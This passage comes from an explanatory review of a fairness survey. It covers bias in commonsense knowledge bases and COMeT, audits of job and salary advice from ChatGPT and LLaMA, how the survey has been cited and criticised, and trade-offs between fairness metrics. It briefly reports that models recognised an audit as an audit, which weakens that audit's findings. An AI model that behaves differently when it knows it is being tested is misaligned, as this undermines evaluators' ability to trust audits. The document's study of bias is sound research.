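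Disparity means that groups differ from one another, either in their scores or in how many statements the database has about them. The team measured it as a variance. For the scores, with Ō as the average over all groups, that is

D = average over t of (O(t) − Ō)²

The square root of a variance, the standard deviation, is easier to read, so the last row of this table uses it:

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
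|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Sentiment labels matching human labels | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Regard labels matching human labels | 75.4% | 60.9% |
| Standard deviation of negative regard between groups | 3.0 points | 15.4 points |

The regard measure showed more favouritism than prejudice towards "CEO", more prejudice than favouritism towards "politician", and a lot of both towards "psychologist". Coverage was very uneven, with no statements about some groups and thousands about others. GenericsKB had only about 90 sentences per group on average, with a standard deviation of 488. For a group with three sentences, one slanted sentence changes the score by 33 percentage points. Some of the extreme scores, such as the 100 per cent negative regard for one GenericsKB target, may therefore be based on very few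 sentences.

### From the knowledge base into a model

Developers use ConceptNet to train other systems, such as COMeT, an early GPT model trained further on ConceptNet triples to generate new ones. Mehrabi and colleagues had COMeT produce ten completions for each combination of a target and one of 34 relations, about 112,000 statements in all. These included (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty).

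COMeT's statements were positive or negative in regard 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for ConceptNet's. For sentiment, the figures were 37.4 and 4.5 per cent. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because COMeT had to produce ten statements for every relation, including "Causes" and "CapableOf", however rarely ConceptNet uses that relation for the group in question. Some of the apparent amplification may come from asking COMeT for more opinionated kinds of statement.

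The team then tried a pre-processing remedy. They removed from the training data every triple that either classifier had labelled positive or negative, and trained COMeT again. Human raters judged about 1,000 statements from each version:

| | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to raters | 55.8% | 60.5% |
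| Valid common sense according to raters | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The raters found a modest improvement in neutrality and a slightly larger loss of quality. The loss was concentrated in statements about origin, where the valid share fell from 41.0 to 30.1 per cent, and religion, where it fell from 55.5 to 45.4 per cent. Statements about professions did not get worse. By one measure, the filter made COMeT's output less even across religions, because the variance between them in the share of neutral sentiment rose from 69 to 104.

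The automatic scores changed surprisingly little, even though the filter had used the same two classifiers to remove every slanted triple they could find. Much of the slant must have another source, and an obvious candidate is the text the GPT model was trained on before ConceptNet.

For *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?* (2022), Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues, including Mehrabi and Morstatter, trained COMeT using different combinations of three language models and two knowledge bases. Larger language models had more nuanced biases, but were more biased than smaller ones in certain categories, such as the usefulness of religions. The team attributed this to the greater knowledge that larger models acquire in their initial training. If that is right, cleaning the knowledge base can remove only part of the bias.

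### "Up to 38.6% of 'facts'"

The university publicised the 2021 study in *'That's Just Common Sense'* (Gruet, 2022), an article whose headline reported bias in "up to 38.6% of 'facts' used by AI". Gruet gives the full range of 3.4 to 38.6 per cent and mentions that the biases were both positive and negative. But according to a subheading, more than a third of the "facts" are biased, which the study did not find.

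The 38.6 per cent figure is for GenericsKB alone, which Gruet calls "a smaller player". The figure for ConceptNet, which the article describes as the most popular database of its kind, is 3.4 per cent. Both figures count praise as well as insults, and they cover only statements about the chosen groups, not general facts such as that water is wet or that dogs bark.

The regard classifier also made many mistakes. On the GenericsKB sentences that people had labelled, the raters agreed with only a third of its "prejudice" labels (a precision of 0.333). It found 81 per cent of the sentences that the raters considered prejudiced (a recall of 0.809). It therefore labelled about 2.4 times as many sentences as prejudiced as the raters did (recall divided by precision). For favouritism, it came within 5 per cent of their count. These ratios may not hold for the whole database, because the team chose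 a labelled sample with plenty of each kind of statement.

VADER's labels matched the raters' more often than the regard classifier's did, and VADER still put the slanted share of GenericsKB at 36.5 per cent, which supports the headline. But a negative word near a group's name is not always a slur. The study's list of negative associations with "British" includes "accident and emergency", a hospital department, and "actual bodily harm", an offence in English law. Both were presumably in the data because they are British terms, so they probably don't support the claim in Gruet's article that the databases discriminate against British people.

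It also says that women "are seen more negatively than men". In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a review of bias in knowledge bases, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) of the University of Hamburg interpret the same study as finding no significant difference between the genders.

Kraft and Usbeck complain more generally that researchers tend to accept a bias metric as valid when its results match familiar stereotypes. Without better validation, they argue, it is hard to tell weak bias from random variation. They were writing about metrics for embeddings, which represent the entries of a knowledge base as lists of numbers, but their complaint also applies, at least in part, to Mehrabi and colleagues' 2021 study. That study used the regard classifier for 329 groups, while *BOLD* (2021), a test of language models, used it only for gender and race because the classifier's training sentences covered so few groups.

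The researchers acknowledged that sentiment and regard produce noisy labels, called them "promising proxies", and checked them against both human judgement and a simple search for loaded words. Regard was better than the word search at finding prejudice, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.472 versus 0.365 in GenericsKB and 0.459 versus 0.172 in ConceptNet. The researchers also hid the groups' names, which kept the classifiers from reacting to them. This is decent support for using the measures to look for groups that a database treats unusually, but much weaker support for the claim that a particular percentage of the statements is biased, particularly since the human raters often disagreed with one another.

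### Auditing large language models

*WinoQueer* (2023) tests language models for anti-LGBTQ+ bias, using stereotypes drawn from a large survey of LGBTQ+ people. It grew out of a pilot benchmark in *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), which Ho-Chun Herbert Chang and Jonathan May of ISI co-wrote. The models tested showed substantial bias, and larger models were not significantly better or worse. Further training on tweets by queer people generally reduced the bias more than training on news stories about them.

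*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023) audited the job advice given by gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and Meta's LLaMA 65B. Both models are now several generations old. The team included the survey's co-author Morstatter, and all its members were at ISI except Robert McCormack, who was at the company Aptima. The researchers told each model about a friend who had just lost a job and might have to go back to a certain country, then asked what jobs the friend should look for in the United States and what these paid. The prompts covered 19 countries, two sets of pronouns and three wordings, with 50 answers to each combination. A baseline prompt mentioned no country.

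Salinas and colleagues took their definition of fairness from the survey and applied it as statistical parity, so that changing the country or the pronoun should leave the recommendations about the same. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs in over 90 per cent of its answers for every other nationality. For Mexicans the figure was below 15 per cent in all three. The median salaries differed just as sharply:

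| | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | LLaMA, men | LLaMA, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $30,000 | $29,000 | $45,000 | $43,000 |
| 18 other countries | $87,000–106,000 | $85,000–106,000 | $55,000–80,000 | $50,000–77,000 |
| No country | $33,000 | $45,000 | $59,000 | $56,000 |

The team had expected the answers without a country, shown in the bottom row, to resemble an average of the others, but the salaries ChatGPT gave were nearly as low as those for Mexicans. The baseline prompt also didn't mention having to leave the United States, so it differs by more than the name of a country. Perhaps a friend who might have to "go back to Switzerland" sounds like a professional on a work visa. The comparison between countries is cleaner because only the country's name changes, and it shows that ChatGPT treated Mexicans differently from 18 other nationalities. It doesn't show whether the model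 lowered salaries for Mexicans or raised them for everyone else.

Gender affected the type of job suggested more than the pay. ChatGPT suggested driving, warehouse and labouring jobs to men more often than to women, by over 20 percentage points in two of the wordings, while LLaMA's largest gap for any type of job was under 10 points. ChatGPT's suggestions often reflected the balance of men and women in American occupations, which is historical bias in the survey's terms.

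Salinas and McCormack then developed a method for drawing out a model's stereotypes through prompts alone, described in *Im not Racist but* (2023). The evidence on more recent models comes from outside ISI and is mixed. Tech Brew reported on a study in which newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted ethnic groups into types of job even more than their predecessors did.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable demographic effect, though their method did detect disparities they had planted to test it. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as an audit, which makes these results weaker evidence of how they would treat real applicants. Being listed first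 helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference measured.

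## How has the survey been used, and what have critics said?

Crossref, a registry that tracks references between scholarly works, recorded 3,513 works citing the survey on 15 April 2026. It counts a citation only when the citing publisher has deposited a reference that matches the journal article, so many citations of the preprint are missing. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) for Fred Morstatter shows 1,143 citations of the survey as of 1 February 2024, about two thirds of his total. The two counts come from different databases, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. The field was also growing quickly, from over 1,000 papers in 2021 to close to 2,000 in 2023, according to *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024).

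### What people cite it for

Researchers often cite the survey as an overview. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists it as one, but describes Caton and Haas's survey as the most exhaustive on methods for reducing bias.

The 2019 preprint by Mehrabi and colleagues is still in use. The guide *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) cites it in at least four notes, and a Purdue University course handed it out in spring 2026. Purdue's students therefore received the claim that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same profile. The authors had replaced that claim nearly five years earlier.

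The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also used the preprint in its voluntary guidance, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). The guidance divides AI bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and cites the preprint among eleven works for this division. Its glossary cites the preprint for only two terms, funding bias and representation bias. Mehrabi and colleagues had dropped funding bias from the journal version eight months earlier.

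The other entry is mislabelled. Schwartz and colleagues give representation bias the definition that the preprint gives *sampling* bias, which arises from non-random sampling of subgroups. The mix-up is understandable because the survey barely distinguishes the two, but it matters in practice. A random sample in which a minority makes up 5 per cent has no representation bias under NIST's definition, even if it contains too few members of that minority for a model to learn from.

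The NIST glossary cites the original sources for most of the bias types that the survey had borrowed. It cites Olteanu and colleagues for five entries, Baeza-Yates for four, and Suresh and Guttag for three, including deployment bias, which the survey leaves out. NIST therefore relies fairly lightly on the survey.

Later papers sometimes misstate definitions. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines Simpson's paradox in nearly the survey's words, although it credits other sources. Mehrabi and colleagues compare trends within subgroups with the trend in the pooled data, but the 2025 paper compares one subgroup with another. This is a mistake because the paradox can occur even when the trend is the same in every subgroup, as in the pasta example.

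Kheya and colleagues make a similar slip with calibration. Their formula uses the model's prediction instead of the actual outcome, so any model that applies the same cut-off score to everyone would satisfy it.

### Do the categories of bias survive?

Later authors have kept most of the survey's names for biases but often grouped them differently. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) replaces the survey's loop with four headings: a biased world, data collection and preparation, model training, and evaluation and deployment. It lists sampling bias separately from representation bias, whereas *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) treats sampling bias as a type of representation bias.

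*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reduces the biases in data to four building blocks: historical, measurement, representation and omitted variable bias. It keeps the label "algorithm to user" but applies it to biases that arise while developers build the algorithm, and it adds "user to world" for those that arise in deployment. This is an improvement, because evaluation bias now fits its category and deployment bias now has one. The work also points out that representation bias can create correlations much like those left by historical bias, so a developer who sees a suspicious pattern may be unable to tell from the data which of the two caused it.

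Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) made a more basic complaint about the whole field in *Bias in Machine Learning*, that "bias" has too many meanings. In machine learning it used to refer mainly to inductive bias, the assumptions a program needs to generalize from examples. They proposed "model bias" for unfairness detected in a system's results, to distinguish it from its possible causes. The survey would have benefited from that distinction, since its list mixes causes with symptoms.

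Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, object that fairness researchers neglect bias in the older sense of systematic error, and therefore where bias comes from. They name Mehrabi and colleagues as one of a few exceptions, and add two arrows to the survey's feedback loop. One runs from data to user, as when an analyst mistakes correlation for causation, and the other from user to user, as when a researcher presents slanted results to others. These arrows make room for cause-effect bias and funding bias, which Mehrabi and colleagues had cut.

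The older sense of "bias" also has a drawback. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski hold that a real and correctly measured difference between groups is not a bias, however unfair it may be. By that standard, an image search for "CEO" that accurately shows 5 per cent women is not biased, and historical bias is often not bias. Yet they include historical bias in their summary of what can go wrong in data collection. They also say that reducing systematic bias always improves a system's performance. That is plausible for errors, but equalizing the error rates for men and women in the Adult data made the model slightly less accurate.

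### Is the survey too narrow?

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2022), published in the same journal as the survey, says that surveys of algorithmic bias tend to cover one source of bias or one class of solutions. It cites Mehrabi and colleagues' survey as an example, from the "fair machine learning perspective". The survey covers bias from data, algorithms and users, so it isn't limited to one source. The criticism of its solutions is fairer, because the three kinds of correction it describes all change a model, its training data or its outputs.

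Orphanou and colleagues give comparable space to detecting bias and to explaining how systems reach their results. One of their examples is an audit of online freelance marketplaces, which ranked women and people of colour lower, partly because other users had rated them lower. Outsiders can often carry out such an audit even if they can't retrain the system.

NIST makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that current remedies concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook human and institutional causes. The Zilly case supports this argument. The judge relied on a COMPAS score in sentencing, although the software's co-creator had not designed it for that, and correcting the data or the algorithm would not have prevented this use. The survey's loop includes users, but mostly as people who click, rate and post, and much less as officials who decide what to do with a score.

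Orphanou and colleagues also explain how they chose their papers. They searched selected journals and conferences from 2008 to 2021 for six keywords, such as "bias" and "accountability", and collected over 245 articles. Mehrabi and colleagues describe no such search. They describe the biases they list as "some of the most general and important" from two earlier papers, with additions from others.

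That is a reasonable way to write an introduction, but it weakens claims that nobody has studied a topic. For example, Mehrabi and colleagues say that fairness to subgroups in community detection (finding clusters in a network) has received no attention in the literature, but a reader can't tell how thoroughly they searched. A documented search can also miss relevant work. Orphanou and colleagues excluded abstract and philosophical articles, a considerable omission when the subject is fairness.

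### A definition without a source

In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler criticise the survey's opening definition of fairness as the absence of "any prejudice or favoritism" towards an individual or group. Mehrabi and colleagues cite no source or theory for it. Putman and colleagues say they chose to criticise this definition because it is typical of the field.

They reviewed 312 articles on the fairness of predictions from real data, published between January 2015 and March 2025, and judged that 81.4 per cent equated fairness with a lack of bias. They counted any article that measured a gap between groups as equating the two unless it explained why that gap mattered in its setting.

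The survey does follow that sentence with ten competing definitions and advises readers to choose one that suits the context. Few researchers seem to do so. Of the 312 articles, 75.3 per cent justified their choice of metric by citing earlier papers that had used it. Another 10.3 per cent gave a plausible argument, and only 4.8 per cent gave evidence that the metric was valid for their purpose. Two articles involved people who use the algorithm, and none involved the people it is used on.

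### One definition of fairness?

Mehrabi and colleagues posed three challenges for the field. One was to combine the definitions of fairness into a single definition, which they hoped would help with the conflicts between them. Instead, the number of definitions has grown. Kheya and colleagues list 16, and Putman and colleagues found 144 mathematically distinct metrics in the articles they reviewed.

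A common notation is easy to supply. Demographic parity, conditional statistical parity and equalized odds can all be written as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Z = z)

where Z is nothing for the first, the legitimate factor L for the second and the true outcome Y for the third. But someone still has to choose Z, and the choices conflict. The share of a group that a model flags is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

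Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If their base rates p differ, the share flagged can be equal across groups only when TPR = FPR. The lender's model would then flag repayers at the same rate as defaulters, which would make it useless.

Another approach is to combine the violations into one score, which is w times the gap between the groups' false positive rates plus 1 − w times the gap between their PPVs. The lender's original model has gaps of 0 and 30 percentage points, so it scores 30(1 − w). The alternative, which wrongly flags only 4 Greens instead of 16, has gaps of 15 and 0 and scores 15w. If w is above two thirds, the original counts as fairer, although it wrongly flags 12 more Greens and no fewer Blues. Choosing w would raise the same disagreement as choosing a definition.

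A unified definition could therefore make the trade-off explicit but couldn't remove it. Mehrabi and colleagues also wanted unification because they thought it nearly impossible to know how a solution designed for one definition would perform under another. That is too pessimistic, because Putman and colleagues found that 787 of the 989 uses of metrics in the articles they reviewed relied on the four counts of right and wrong predictions. If researchers published those counts for each group, anyone could work out most of the other metrics.

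### Equity and the search for unfairness

The second challenge was to move from equality, which gives everyone the same resources or outcomes, to equity, which gives people what they need to succeed. Putman and colleagues' figures suggest that the field has not moved far. A likely reason is that equity is hard to express as a rule about predictions. The lender's model assumes that 50 Blues would default. An equitable lender might ask how many of them would repay with smaller instalments, but it would need to know how different loans affect different people, which records of ordinary loans may not show.

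Researchers have made more progress on the third challenge, searching for unfairness in a given dataset. When Mehrabi and colleagues wrote the survey, they could point to a method that finds Simpson's paradox automatically and to early toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360. Microsoft, Amazon and LinkedIn have also backed tools for checking models. These tools make it easy to calculate many metrics, which creates a new problem that critics call fairness washing, or running the tests and reporting only those the model passes. The lender could truthfully announce that its model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds without mentioning the three definitions it fails.

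### When a system writes instead of classifying

Of Putman and colleagues' articles, 90.1 per cent dealt with yes-or-no predictions. Chatbots produce text instead. Kheya and colleagues begin their survey with Google's Bard describing boys as wanting to achieve goals and girls as wanting love and affection. But the formulas in their list of definitions all require a prediction or a score, which Bard's description doesn't provide.

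Equal opportunity, equalized odds, treatment equality and calibration all compare a prediction with what really happened. A story or a letter of recommendation usually has no true outcome to compare it with, so these definitions don't apply. Demographic parity can be adapted by measuring something in the text, such as its regard for a person or the salary it suggests, and requiring the average to be the same whichever group the prompt mentions. The result depends on the choice of measure, and regard, sentiment and toxicity have led to different conclusions about the same model. A salary is a safer measure because no second program has to judge the tone of the text.

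Changing one word in a language model's prompt and running it again shows only how the model responds to that word. This makes testing for counterfactual fairness look easier with a language model, but it is equivalent to changing the entry for race on a form.

The survey's account of bias applies to chatbots better than its definitions of fairness do. Text written by people can contain historical bias, and a collection of it can leave out some groups. The feedback loop the survey describes also applies, since people post what chatbots write and developers may train the next model on it.

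The older definitions also apply whenever a language model makes a decision. An employer that uses one to sort applicants into "interview" and "reject" can apply all ten definitions, but those that depend on the true outcome require the employer to find out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.
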